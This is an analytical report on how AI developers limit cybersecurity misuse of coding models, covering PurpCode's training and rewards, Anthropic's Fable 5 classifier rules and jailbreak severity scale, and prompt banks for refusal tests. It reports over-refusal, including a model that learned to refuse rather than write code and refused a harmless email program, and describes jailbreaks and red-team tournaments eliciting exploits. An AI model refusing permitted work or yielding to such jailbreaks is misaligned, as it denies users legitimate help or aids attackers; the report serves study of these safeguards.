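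The ban on explanations also covers "identifying code vulnerabilities". Read literally, this means the model may explain what a snippet does but not where it is weak. A programmer who pastes in a login page and asks what is wrong with it wants that information. The instructions used to generate training examples are stricter, requiring the model to check any code the user supplies for vulnerabilities and to prepare a refusal if it finds one. A later step lets the model help with the safe part of a request, so it might still supply a corrected page. But the rules seem poorly suited to the most common reason for asking an assistant about security flaws, which is to fix them.

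PurpCode also bans repeating or reworking forbidden content that the user has supplied, which OpenAI's transformation exception allows to a limited extent. The ban seems to come from how the team graded the model, and it does more to protect the model's score than to prevent attacks. The team warns in its rules that static analysers, programs that scan code for known flaws without running it, will check every snippet in an answer, including examples of what not to do. It acknowledges that repeating a user's flawed code adds no harm but can still set off an analyser.

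### How PurpCode learns its rules

PurpCode's training resembles OpenAI's and draws on the same earlier work. In the rule-learning stage, the prompt contains the rules, along with hints about flaws the request might invite. The hints are needed because a widely used public catalogue lists 943 types of software weakness, far too many for one prompt. The model writes eight answers, automatic checks discard those that break a rule, and the team fine-tunes the model on one of the remaining answers. During fine-tuning, a short reminder replaces the full rules.

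PurpCode begins each answer with a written analysis of what the user wants and whether it can help safely. It then helps, refuses with a one-sentence reason, or rejects the unsafe part of the request and helps with the rest.

Reinforcement learning follows, with about 143,000 tasks. Some 78,000 are designed to elicit insecure code, 46,000 are ordinary programming problems and 11,000 are basic security questions. Only 8,000 are requests for help with malicious activity, so most of the safety training concerns whether the model's code is secure.

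Under most of PurpCode's rewards, an answer earns 1 if it passes every check and 0 if it fails any. The checks for basic security questions count a refusal as a failure, which discourages the model from avoiding the subject. For secure coding, the team found that the model had learned to avoid insecure code by writing no code at all, so they gave full reward only for secure code and 0.8 for a refusal without code.

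Refusing earns 0.8, so the model gains by writing code only when it is more than 80% sure the code will pass the check. If it expects a 70% chance of passing, writing the code earns 0.7 on average, less than refusing would. The ordinary programming problems discourage refusal, because an answer without working code earns nothing there.

When a user asks for help with an attack, PurpCode's reward gives every safe answer full marks, whether it's a bare refusal or a careful explanation of how to defend against the attack. OpenAI's formula would reward the explanation much more. The team's illustration of the model's reasoning shows the effect of this kind of training. A user asks for a program that sends an email and tells the model not to consider security measures. The model refuses, although it could have written a secure version without breaking any of its rules.

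### PurpCode's over-refusal test and results

The team built the XSCode test to check whether PurpCode was safe only because it refused so many requests. They generated about 5,000 harmless programming requests around words from the catalogue of weaknesses, filtered them automatically, and had six graduate students select the best 589. A request might ask for a function that "injects" sample records into a test database. The score is the share of requests that a model answers with secure code, so refusals and security flaws both lower the score.

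PurpCode-32B scored 93.5% on XSCode, compared with 85.9% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 84.7% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. It answered 92.7% of the 750 harmless requests that resemble malicious activity, about the same as o4-mini but fewer than Claude Sonnet 4, which answered 96.1%. Both tests consist of requests for code, so neither measures how often PurpCode refuses a reasonable request for an explanation.

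On 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, PurpCode-32B gave a safe response 99.2% of the time. The two commercial models did slightly better, and the PurpCode team considers the test too easy to distinguish between good models. The team had also replaced the test's original judge, which it considered too strict because the judge often flagged conceptual explanations that no one could act on. The new judge applies PurpCode's own definition of a violation, which seems fairer for knowledge requests but makes the score depend on that definition.

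A smaller experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model shows the effect of each training stage. The team also trained the same starting model with SafeCoder and ProSec, two earlier methods for producing secure code.

| Test (% of requests) | Starting model | After rule learning | After reinforcement learning | SafeCoder | ProSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to requests for help with attacks | 99.1 | 99.1 | 96.2 | 99.5 | 82.5 |
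| Harmless requests resembling malicious activity, answered | 90.1 | 93.9 | 97.9 | 26.3 | 94.3 |
| XSCode requests answered with secure code | 83.9 | 84.7 | 97.3 | 51.1 | 96.3 |

SafeCoder has the best safety score (first row), but it answered barely a quarter of the harmless requests (second row). ProSec had roughly the opposite problem, answering more of the harmless requests but scoring poorly on safety.

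Reinforcement learning made PurpCode much less prone to over-refusal, but its safe responses to attack requests fell from 99.1% to 96.2%. The team attributes the drop to randomness and reports slight improvements in the 32-billion-parameter version. Randomness in training may well be the cause, but a rise from about 9 to 38 failures per 1,000 is large for chance variation in the test itself, and a model that refuses less has more opportunities to give harmful help. After rule learning alone, the larger version refused far more of the harmless lookalike requests than its starting model had, and it needed reinforcement learning to recover.

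### What the Amazon competition contributed

PurpCode was developed for the Amazon Nova AI Challenge of 2024–2025, in which five university teams built safer coding models and five others attacked them. It won among the defending teams. In each tournament, an attacking team could hold 200 trial conversations with a model and then submit up to 200 more as attempts to make it break the rules.

Amazon supplied an 8-billion-parameter model for the contest. In the third tournament, the team's version resisted the attacks 32.8% of the time before any safety training, 66.7% after rule learning and 81.3% after reinforcement learning. Simple text filters changed the rate by about one percentage point. The final rate was almost 98% in the first two tournaments, so the attackers had apparently improved.

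Most of this concerned insecure code. The flaws attackers elicited most often included failing to close files properly and using weak encryption. A defence rate of 81.3% is therefore weak evidence about how readily the model would write malware.

The PurpCode team found that public collections of malicious requests seldom asked for code that would run, so it wrote 1,800 new requests in 13 categories, including keyloggers and ransomware. It used them to train its competition model but not PurpCode-32B. A model trained only on the public collections would get many requests to explain attacks but few to program them. That could be one reason the coding models Young and Moody tested refused knowledge requests more often than code requests, though nobody has tested this explanation.

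After each round, the team used the attacks to broaden its training data and adjust its filters. It also found that when one filter wrongly rejected secure code, the model sometimes gave unsafe answers later in the same conversation. According to *PurpCode*, this was less likely when the filter let the original answer through.

### One question under both methods

If a user asks how keyloggers go unnoticed and wants an example in Python, both methods should lead to a general explanation and no hidden keylogger. OpenAI's model would probably describe the common techniques, suggest ways to detect them and leave out the working details. Under PurpCode's rules, the model may share general security knowledge and should reject only the unsafe part of a request, so it could give almost the same answer. Its training provides less incentive to do so, however, because refusing the whole request would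 also count as safe.

OpenAI's policy and PurpCode's rules could differ over a harmless demonstration, such as a short program that records key presses only in its own window. The test in OpenAI's policy is whether the program would materially lower the barrier to harm, and it hardly would. PurpCode's rule covers any code that "could enable" malicious activity, which could more easily be read to include a beginner's exercise. PurpCode's rules might still allow the program, because they define a malicious request as one that could enable such activity in most contexts.

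The two approaches differ more when a user pastes in their own program and asks whether an attacker could get past it. A model trained like GPT-5 can weigh how much the answer would help an attacker, which is very little for an unpublished homework project. PurpCode's rules forbid naming the flaw, however minor the program.

### Where a graded answer can still go wrong

Safe-completions and PurpCode both score one answer at a time. Suppose a harmful project needs ten pieces of knowledge and each answer supplies one. Every answer may deserve a high safety score because none helps much on its own, yet the user ends up with all ten. This is especially likely with software, because malicious programs share many parts with ordinary ones.

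Longer conversations give some reason for concern. The GPT-5 system card reports that Microsoft's red team occasionally succeeded against GPT-5 Thinking with attacks tailored over several turns, though these took a lot of effort and generally produced only moderately harmful results. PurpCode's rules include a warning that malicious intent may emerge over several turns, but its reinforcement learning used only single requests. Against one multi-turn attack, PurpCode-32B gave safe responses 87.8% of the time, less often than in most of the single-turn tests. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.7% on the same attack in the competition version of the PurpCode paper and 95.1% in the other version, so it is unclear which model did better.

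OpenAI has since begun to assess more than single answers. It tests Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which usually no single message reveals the user's intent, and it has a system that combines warning signs from separate conversations. Malware may be harder to catch this way, since a user who asks only programming questions may give no warning signs.

A partial answer can also mislead an honest user who doesn't realise it is partial. OpenAI's helpfulness score rewards "transparent, well-reasoned refusals", and GPT-5 told the user in the pyrotechnics example what it was leaving out. But the instructions for a general answer don't require such a notice, and the experiments' rubrics don't include one, so an answer that omits half of the relevant methods can receive the same marks whether or not it discloses the omission. PurpCode's instruction to reject the unsafe part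 is a little better in this respect, because the user can see a rejection.

Users who are refused outright know to look elsewhere, but they may not notice when an answer is incomplete. A network administrator who asks how attackers get around a particular defence, and receives three of the five common methods, may protect against those three and believe the work is finished. Omissions in code can be even harder to notice. If a model leaves the one dangerous step out of a test script without saying so, the script may run without errors and report that a vulnerable server is safe.

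## Anthropic's published blocking rules for Claude Fable 5

For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic relies on safety classifiers in addition to training. In early July 2026, it published a list of cybersecurity requests the classifiers should and shouldn't block. The list is far more specific than Claude's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec.

Anthropic published the blocking rules for Fable 5 just after the US government had forced the model off the market. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, and on 12 June the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government acted after learning of the Amazon researchers' jailbreak, in which the model identified vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one.

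The weaker models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with its new classifier.

### The four classes of request

Anthropic trains the classifiers to tell four classes of security request apart:

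| Class | Examples | Anthropic's reason | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing or debugging malware; sabotaging power or water systems; hiding programs from antivirus software | Helps attackers far more than defenders | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits; penetration testing; finding flaws that other models can't easily find | Ordinary professional work that imitates an attack | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
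| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find; testing encryption protocols | Serves defence more than attack | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding; malware reverse engineering; security education | Little or no chance of abuse | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic admits that defenders regularly carry out some of the prohibited activities. For example, a company might hide a program from antivirus software to test its own antivirus product. Anthropic prohibits these activities anyway because they can do so much harm and real attackers use them so often. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, Anthropic's help page for two other lines of Claude models, describes the prohibited activities as "almost always used maliciously", which is simpler but doesn't fit the antivirus example very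 well.

Blocking high-risk dual use is harder to justify, because the category includes much of security professionals' daily work. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its systems, gets in by an unexpected route, gains extra privileges and moves from one machine to the next, just as a criminal would. According to Anthropic, the difference is who does the work and under what authorisation. Neither is visible in the wording of a request, so Fable 5's classifiers block the whole category. On some other Claude models, professionals can get these blocks lifted through the Cyber Verification Program.

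Users can't tell from the list whether a low-risk dual-use request will be blocked. If an administrator asks for help scanning the company's public web servers, either an answer or a block would be consistent with Anthropic's description. Benign requests should go through, including requests for help with installing updates, searching logs for signs of a break-in and fixing known flaws.

Anthropic excludes some related subjects from these rules, including cheating in games and fraud without malware. Separate classifiers cover some of these subjects.

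### Where the rules depart from the code-knowledge split

Much of the list separates harmful code from the knowledge behind it. Fable 5's classifiers should block any request to develop, improve, modify or debug malware. That category includes spyware, and so presumably any keylogger that hides from the machine's owner. The classifiers should allow news, policy discussion, high-level descriptions of cyber activity, questions about historical vulnerabilities, and anything a student could find in a textbook or on Wikipedia, such as what a keylogger is.

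Malware reverse engineering, which means taking a malicious program apart to work out what it does, doesn't fit this pattern. Anthropic classes it as benign, even though a good analysis can describe the program in far more detail than a high-level explanation would. Defenders need the analysis to recognise and clean up an infection, and an attacker who already has the program gains less from it.

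If the analyst from the Model Spec discussion asks Fable 5 what the damaged ransomware sample does, that is reverse engineering and should be allowed. Asking it to repair the sample so that it runs is malware debugging, which Anthropic prohibits. In practice, the first request may fail too. Anthropic warned in October 2026 that the classifiers on its generally available models may interrupt malware analysis. Anthropic could have changed the rule since July, or the classifiers could be making mistakes on requests full of malicious code.

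Vulnerability finding is an exception to the split in the other direction, because Fable 5's classifiers should block some findings that are only information. Under the July rules, this depends on whether other widely available models could easily find the flaw, in which case the finding is classed as low-risk. Anthropic is particularly concerned about very complex flaws that typically only top security experts can identify.

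Ordinary prose can also fall into the prohibited class. A phishing email that delivers malware is prohibited, but one that only asks the victim for money is fraud and falls outside these rules. The two emails could have nearly identical wording and differ only in the attachment.

Most entries on the list name an activity without distinguishing requests for a program from requests for an explanation. "Defense evasion", for example, could cover both a tool that hides malware and a lesson on how such tools work, though the lesson could equally count as education. Anthropic probably allows a short overview and blocks a detailed manual, but it gives no example between the two. The Model Spec and the constitution leave the same gap, but here a classifier makes the decision, and Anthropic has set it to block requests that don't look clearly safe.

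### What the safety margin costs

The low-risk class overlaps considerably with the safety margin. When Anthropic widens the margin, it blocks more low-risk requests and some benign ones.

Anthropic widened the margin for Fable 5 because the underlying model was unusually good at cyberattacks and the company wanted to release its other abilities without a long wait. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch announcement, describes conservative tuning as a way of releasing the model "both safely and quickly". A more accurate classifier would have needed a smaller margin but would presumably have taken longer to build. Releasing the model early therefore meant blocking more harmless requests.

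At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on disruption and doesn't measure how often the classifiers are wrong. It is also an average over all users, most of whom probably never ask about security. For example, if 4% of all sessions triggered a cybersecurity block and 10% touched on security, then 40% of the sessions that touched on security would run into a block.

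The launch figure also predates the classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon report, and this newer classifier blocks more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging. The margin probably affects people who work on code more than people who ask about it. A programmer who asks Fable 5 to look for mistakes in a login page is requesting something close to vulnerability finding, while a student who asks what a computer worm means isn't close to a prohibited activity.

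### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic published the blocking rules with a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Until then the industry had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was, so governments had no agreed standard for when to act. In June the government had restricted two models over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies helping develop the scale.

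A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes:

- Capability gain, or uplift, is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
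- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a way of slipping commands into a website's database, is CJS-0 if it comes from common tutorials.

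Capability gain matters more than the other axes because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known the jailbreak is. Assessors score capability gain by comparing the model's output with what an attacker could get from vulnerability scanners, public collections of exploits or other deployed models. The top score of 4 requires output at the level of a security expert, or output that greatly speeds up an expert's work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.

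The score also depends on the quality of the output. For example, if a jailbroken model lists a hundred suspected flaws and only three are real, Anthropic lowers the score because the attacker still needs expertise to pick out those three.

Above zero, the scores add up, which can produce odd rankings. A jailbreak with a slight capability gain could outscore one with an enormous gain if the first is broad, easy and public and the second is narrow, difficult and secret. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, even if half the world's companies run the vulnerable software. Anthropic partly corrects for this by letting assessors raise the final level, though they can't lower it. Reasons to raise it include a fix that will take a long time, a jailbreak that becomes worse in combination with others, and an output that is severe enough by itself, such as a new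 critical flaw in widely used software.

The Amazon jailbreak would presumably have scored at or near zero on this scale, since weaker models could reproduce everything it produced. The scale therefore supports Anthropic's side of its disagreement with the government. That is a reason for someone other than the model's developer to do the scoring, though it doesn't make the scale wrong.

### The same discovery on two dates

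Anthropic scores its Log4Shell example at two dates. In December 2021, only the jailbroken model can find the flaw, so the capability gain is high and the assessment continues to the other three axes. If the technique works only for Log4Shell, breadth adds nothing to the score. Assessors could still raise the final level, because Anthropic allows this for outputs such as a new, hard-to-find flaw in widely deployed software.

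Any scanner would find the flaw today, so capability gain is zero and the assessment stops at CJS-0. In the first days after the flaw became public, only some scanners could detect it, so the score would presumably have been in between.

The scale measures only what the model contributes, so Log4Shell can score zero even though a server that nobody has updated since 2021 is as vulnerable as it ever was. Because that contribution can change over time, a rating means little without a date. Anthropic compares its proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the usual way of rating software flaws, but its base score describes the flaw itself and doesn't fall as detection tools improve.

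Anthropic judges information largely by how much it adds, but it blocks Fable 5 from writing harmful code even when the code adds nothing. Writing an exploit is high-risk dual use whether the flaw is a day or five years old, and writing malware is prohibited even if the result is no better than what an attacker could download. The rules mention what is already available mainly when covering vulnerability finding and textbook knowledge.

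This difference has some practical justification. A classifier can usually recognise a request for ransomware from the text alone, but when someone asks for a program to be checked for flaws, it can't tell whether the program contains an easy one, a difficult one or none. The difference also fits Young and Moody's argument about ready-to-run code. Even if an exploit is available elsewhere, a model saves the attacker work by adapting it to the target and getting it running, and a comparison with what the public already knows could miss that.

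### Source code and compiled programs in Fable 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September, replaces the July rule on vulnerability finding with a distinction between source code and compiled binaries. Source code is the text programmers write and read, and a binary is the machine-readable version in which most commercial software ships. Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, but its classifiers should block the same search in a binary.

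Anthropic's reason is that defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the binary. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons for examining binaries. For instance, a hospital that wants to check the software in a scanner it bought probably can't get the source code from the manufacturer.

The exception could also help attackers, who can read the source code of open-source software as easily as anyone else. Log4Shell was a flaw in open-source software, and two months before the September rule, Anthropic had used its discovery in 2021 as an example of a severe breach. Under that rule, the classifiers should allow a user's request for Fable 5.1 to look for an unknown flaw of the same kind.

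Anthropic's test results suggest why it may have considered this acceptable. In one test, models had to find a flaw in open-source software without hints and then develop it towards an exploit, working from about 830 starting points in 228 projects. Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, found something in 78.7% of trials, compared with 79.4% for Claude Opus 5, which was already on general release and had the same permission to search source code. Attackers blocked from searching with Fable 5.1 could therefore have got similar results from Opus 5.

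The two models differed much more at writing exploits. Mythos 5.1 achieved the top exploit score on 17 targets and Opus 5 on 4. In a separate test with flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Opus 5. Under the uplift standard, these figures would support allowing the search while still blocking exploits.

They are less reassuring about the most difficult flaws, which the July rule was mainly meant to address. Every starting point in the first test had an input already known to crash the software. Two models can do equally well on such targets even if only one could find a flaw that experts have missed for years.

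Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.1 has a wider safety margin but wrongly blocks fewer requests than Fable 5 did at launch. Both can be true because a classifier that separates harmful from harmless requests more accurately leaves fewer harmless ones near the boundary, so moving the boundary outwards blocks fewer of them. Anthropic had also started allowing searches of source code, which are a large group of requests. It tested the classifiers on a sample of real traffic that a model judge had labelled purely defensive, and Fable 5.1 blocked much less of it than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5.

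The newer system checks requests in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes on anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the conversation, and the system uses both results to determine whether to block it. Anthropic trained this system mostly on long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because it expects large-scale abuse to take that form. As a result, the system may be better at recognising someone building an attack than someone asking for a dangerous explanation.

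Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the cybersecurity and biology safeguards made it possible to offer Fable to everyone. Safeguards are still the only difference between Fable and Mythos, as Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Whether a customer can use the model's full ability to write exploits therefore depends on the classifiers and on whether that customer has access to Mythos.

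### Can a moving baseline work?

There is a good argument for judging a model's help by what it adds to what other tools already provide. If several free tools will point out a flaw, blocking one model from doing so protects nobody and may stop the owner from fixing it. But it is hard to keep track of what the other tools can do.

The standard works best when there is time to investigate. After the Amazon report, Anthropic had a specific set of outputs and a little over two weeks to test whether other models could match them. Even then, the result depends on how fair the comparison is. A weaker model may confirm a flaw when a tester points it to the right file but never find it in a million lines of code, a difference that would matter to an attacker.

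Under the July rule, a classifier was supposed to separate flaws that other models could find from those they couldn't. But it has to decide in moments, without first running every rival model on the user's program, and nobody knows which kind of flaw a program contains until something has found it. Fable 5.1's classifiers instead check whether the user has supplied source code or a binary. That is much easier to enforce, though it doesn't measure how hard the flaw is to find.

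Anthropic passes blocked requests to an Opus model, currently Opus 4.8, which also limits uplift without constant measurement. According to Anthropic, the classifiers fired consistently in its cybersecurity tests, so Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on those tasks and gives attackers no uplift over it. The baseline is a specific model that the public can already use. If it becomes outdated, the blocking will be too cautious, which inconveniences defenders but doesn't help attackers. This argument doesn't hold for requests that get past the classifiers or for searches of source code, which Fable 5.1 now handles itself.

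Whether a model's help counts as dangerous can depend on the baseline developers compare it with. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it described uplift as help that malicious actors couldn't have received from other sources, such as search engines. By July it was also comparing the model with other AI models. Fable 5's advantage over a search engine is much larger than its advantage over GPT-5.5. If a rival model can find a flaw but a classifier usually stops it, counting that ability as widely available would overstate what an attacker can get.

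The most serious weakness is that small increases add up. Suppose each month's best public model finds 5% more flaws than the previous month's. Each release could pass a test of relative uplift, but after a year the best model would find about 80% more flaws than at the start. A cautious developer's baseline also rises whenever a less cautious competitor releases a more capable model, so the least cautious company can set the standard for everyone.

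Fixed thresholds would avoid this. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes efforts by companies, governments and civil society to define them, for example by whether a model automates a multi-stage break-in. Anthropic already uses similar tiers to decide which safeguards a new model needs, and a competitor's release doesn't change a model's tier. A model in the lower tier can give meaningful technical help with known methods of attack, and one in the upper tier can run entire operations by itself and develop new methods. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier but getting closer to the upper one.

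*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) instead estimates uplift from its effects. Its nine risk models break attacks into steps and estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. This method could detect a gradual increase that comparisons with last month's models would miss. But the estimates rely on the opinions of experts and of language models simulating experts, so they are too uncertain to determine whether Fable should answer a particular question.

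Developers could reasonably use fixed thresholds to decide how strong a model's safeguards must be, and relative uplift to judge a particular jailbreak. Fixed thresholds alone would block a lot of help that is freely available elsewhere. If developers used only relative uplift, the permitted level of danger could rise indefinitely, as long as it rose slowly and at several companies together.

In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had launched Fable 5.2 with safeguards it considered strong enough for the public.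 The two judgements can both be right, because a missed request does more damage when the model is further ahead of everything else available. The pause also keeps Anthropic's newer models from raising the baseline of what is widely available, though a competitor could still raise it by releasing a model of similar ability.

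## Sorting test requests into code and knowledge: the Nevada prompt banks

Young and Moody, information-systems researchers at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, complain that existing tests mix requests for code with requests for knowledge. To separate the two, they gathered thousands of requests from those tests and had language models sort them. They released a prompt bank, a labelled collection for other researchers to use. A second, larger bank followed.

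Suppose model A refuses 90% of code requests and 10% of knowledge requests, and model B does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of each, both models score 50%. On a test that is four-fifths code, A scores 74% and B scores 26%, although neither model has changed. In general, if *p* is the share of code requests in a test, and a model refuses a share *c* of the code requests and a share *k* of the knowledge requests, then:

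refusal rate = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *k*

A published refusal rate covers code and knowledge requests together. To work out how the model treats each kind, a reader also needs the proportion of each in the test and the refusal rate for at least one of them.

The mix varies widely in practice. RMCBench (2024) is a set of 473 requests for malware. CySecBench (2025) has 12,662 cybersecurity requests, which its creators generated with language models. AdvBench (2023) is a general set of 520 short harmful requests that researchers have reused in many later studies. Using the shares of code requests that Young and Moody's judges found, the two imaginary models would score as follows:

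| Collection | Share of code requests | Model A refuses | Model B refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMCBench | 100% | 90% | 10% |
| CySecBench, after filtering | 38% | 41% | 59% |
| AdvBench | 25% | 30% | 70% |

A tester using RMCBench would conclude that A is much more cautious than B, while one using AdvBench would conclude the opposite.

Young and Moody somewhat overstate their case when they write that nearly all tests of malicious-code refusal mix code and knowledge requests. Two of the four collections in their first bank contain only code requests, and four of the eight in their second are at least 99% code. Mixing within a single test is a real problem for AdvBench and CySecBench, but the more common problem is that people compare scores from tests with different mixes.

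### How the first bank was made

The four source collections together held 17,175 requests. The fourth, MalwareBench (2025), consists of 320 handwritten requests for malware, each reworded with eleven jailbreak methods to make 3,520 versions. Young and Moody kept only the 320 originals because the rewording would have made it harder to see the effect of asking for code.

They also cut CySecBench from 12,662 requests to 1,820 with a deliberately loose filter that looked for phrases such as "write", "develop" or "create a script". The judges later classed 1,125 of those 1,820 requests as knowledge, so a test designer who relied on keywords alone would have mislabelled more than 60% of them as requests for code.

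That left 3,133 requests for five model judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and Alibaba. Young and Moody chose different vendors because models from a single company might make the same mistakes. Two of the five, GPT-5.3-Codex and Qwen3-Coder-Next, specialise in programming.

Each judge received the same instructions and eight examples. A request counted as code if the expected output was working software, and as knowledge if it was text. The verb didn't matter, so a request to "develop" a plan for stealing confidential data counted as knowledge. So did requests for tutorials, detailed plans and step-by-step instructions. The knowledge category is therefore much wider than the usual example of explaining how a keylogger works suggests, and it includes answers that OpenAI's Model Spec forbids as actionable steps.

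The judges had to label each request as either code or knowledge. Young and Moody tried a version with four labels, including "mixed" and "unclear", but dropped it because the judges disagreed more often, mostly about what counted as mixed. A binary choice is easier to analyse, but it doesn't identify requests for both, which are common. For example, someone who asks how keyloggers go unnoticed and wants an example in Python is asking for knowledge and code, but each judge has to pick one.

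Each request received the label that at least three of the five judges chose. Young and Moody call this rule conservative because it would exclude any request on which neither label got three votes. But with five judges and two labels, that can happen only if some judges fail to answer, so a request that splits the panel three to two still goes into the bank.

According to the paper on the first bank, every request reached three votes, but the paper's breakdown includes requests whose label won with only two votes after two judges failed to answer. When the researchers later compared their two banks, they counted 98 requests from the first as ambiguous.

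The panel classed 1,618 requests as code and 1,515 as knowledge. After a final quality check, the first bank contained 1,554 code requests and 388 knowledge requests. Almost all of the missing knowledge requests are the 1,125 from CySecBench, which Young and Moody left out. They took every knowledge request from AdvBench, partly to stay comparable with earlier safety research that used it. This choice strongly affects their later results.

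A list of well-phrased requests for malware can help attackers as well as researchers. For the first bank, Young and Moody planned to publish the labels and software openly but give the request text only to researchers who apply.

### What kappa measures

Judges can agree by luck. If two people label requests by tossing coins, they will agree about half the time. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic from 1971, measures how far a panel's agreement exceeds what luck would produce:

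κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected if the judges had labelled at random, using each label as often as the panel did overall. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Observed agreement is calculated by counting pairs of judges. Five judges form ten pairs. All ten agree if the vote is unanimous, six if it splits four to one, and four if it splits three to two. In the first bank, all five judges gave a usable label for 2,488 requests. They were unanimous on 2,170, split four to one on 194 and split three to two on 124, so on average about 93.9% of pairs agreed. Random labelling would have produced about 50.7%. Kappa is therefore (0.939 − 0.507) / (1 − 0.507), or 0.876. On a widely used scale, anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect".

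That calculation leaves out 645 requests, about a fifth of the total, because at least one judge returned an error or an unreadable answer. Google's Gemini 3 Flash failed on 430 by itself. If these requests were harder to classify than the rest, 0.876 is a little too high.

For comparison, *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) describes three model judges that decided whether coding models had gone along with a malicious command disguised as a routine task. The judges agreed moderately on Gemini's answers (kappa 0.51), and each flagged between 87.8% and 96.9% of them. They agreed far less on Qwen's answers (kappa −0.06). One judge flagged 94.8% and another only 22.4%, so a researcher using a single judge could have reported very different results depending on which one they chose. Gemini had usually stated that it would run the command, whereas Qwen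 had often acknowledged it and then moved on to the programming task without clearly committing.

Kappa is unreliable when nearly every request has the same label. Random labelling would also produce almost complete agreement, so the formula divides one tiny number by another. For MalwareBench, Young and Moody reported a kappa of 1.000 in the first bank and −0.006 in the second, even though the requests were the same and 98.9% of pairs in the second bank still agreed. The plain percentage of agreement is more informative for collections like this.

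The collections that contain both kinds of request are a better test of the judges. In the first bank, kappa was 0.942 for AdvBench and 0.775 for CySecBench. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how well the split works in security, because CySecBench is entirely about cyberattacks, while AdvBench includes requests such as one for a detailed plan for a terrorist attack, which is obviously not a request for software. In the second bank, the judges voted three to two for knowledge on a CySecBench request to "develop" a method of disguising what a program does.

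### A second bank and a mostly new panel

For the second bank, the researchers added four collections and reran the original four, for a total of 6,675 requests. They also replaced the judges with models that were free or cheap to use. The new panel labelled 4,748 requests as code and 1,923 as knowledge, and four remained ambiguous. The ambiguous requests were all for a video game or app promoting something harmful, which could mean either a finished program or an idea for one.

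The researchers treat the change of judges as their strongest evidence. If a different panel sorts the same requests the same way, the labels probably don't depend on the quirks of particular models. The two panels gave the same label to 2,959 of the 3,133 shared requests, or 94.45%. They agreed on 97.62% of the requests that neither panel found ambiguous. Agreement was again lowest for CySecBench, at 91.3%.

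They describe the two panels as having no judge in common, but their own lists show Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next on both. GLM-5.1 on the second panel is also a newer version of GLM-5 on the first, and each panel included a different OpenAI model. The second panel was therefore mostly, but not entirely, new. The overlap doesn't account for the result. When the researchers removed Qwen3-Coder-Next from the second panel, only 181 of the 6,675 labels changed, and most changes of this kind turned a clear label into an ambiguous one.

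Kappa for the whole second bank was 0.767, down from 0.876. The researchers attribute the drop to harder requests, but that can't fully explain it, because kappa also fell on requests that hadn't changed, from 0.775 to 0.664 for CySecBench and from 0.942 to 0.910 for AdvBench. One new judge, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, disagreed with the others unusually often. Without it, kappa for the whole bank would have been 0.832.

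Another judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, never labelled 123 of the requests, 115 of them from AdvBench. A content filter at the service hosting the model apparently blocked them because of the text they contained, although the judge's task was harmless. It only had to answer with one word, "code" or "knowledge".

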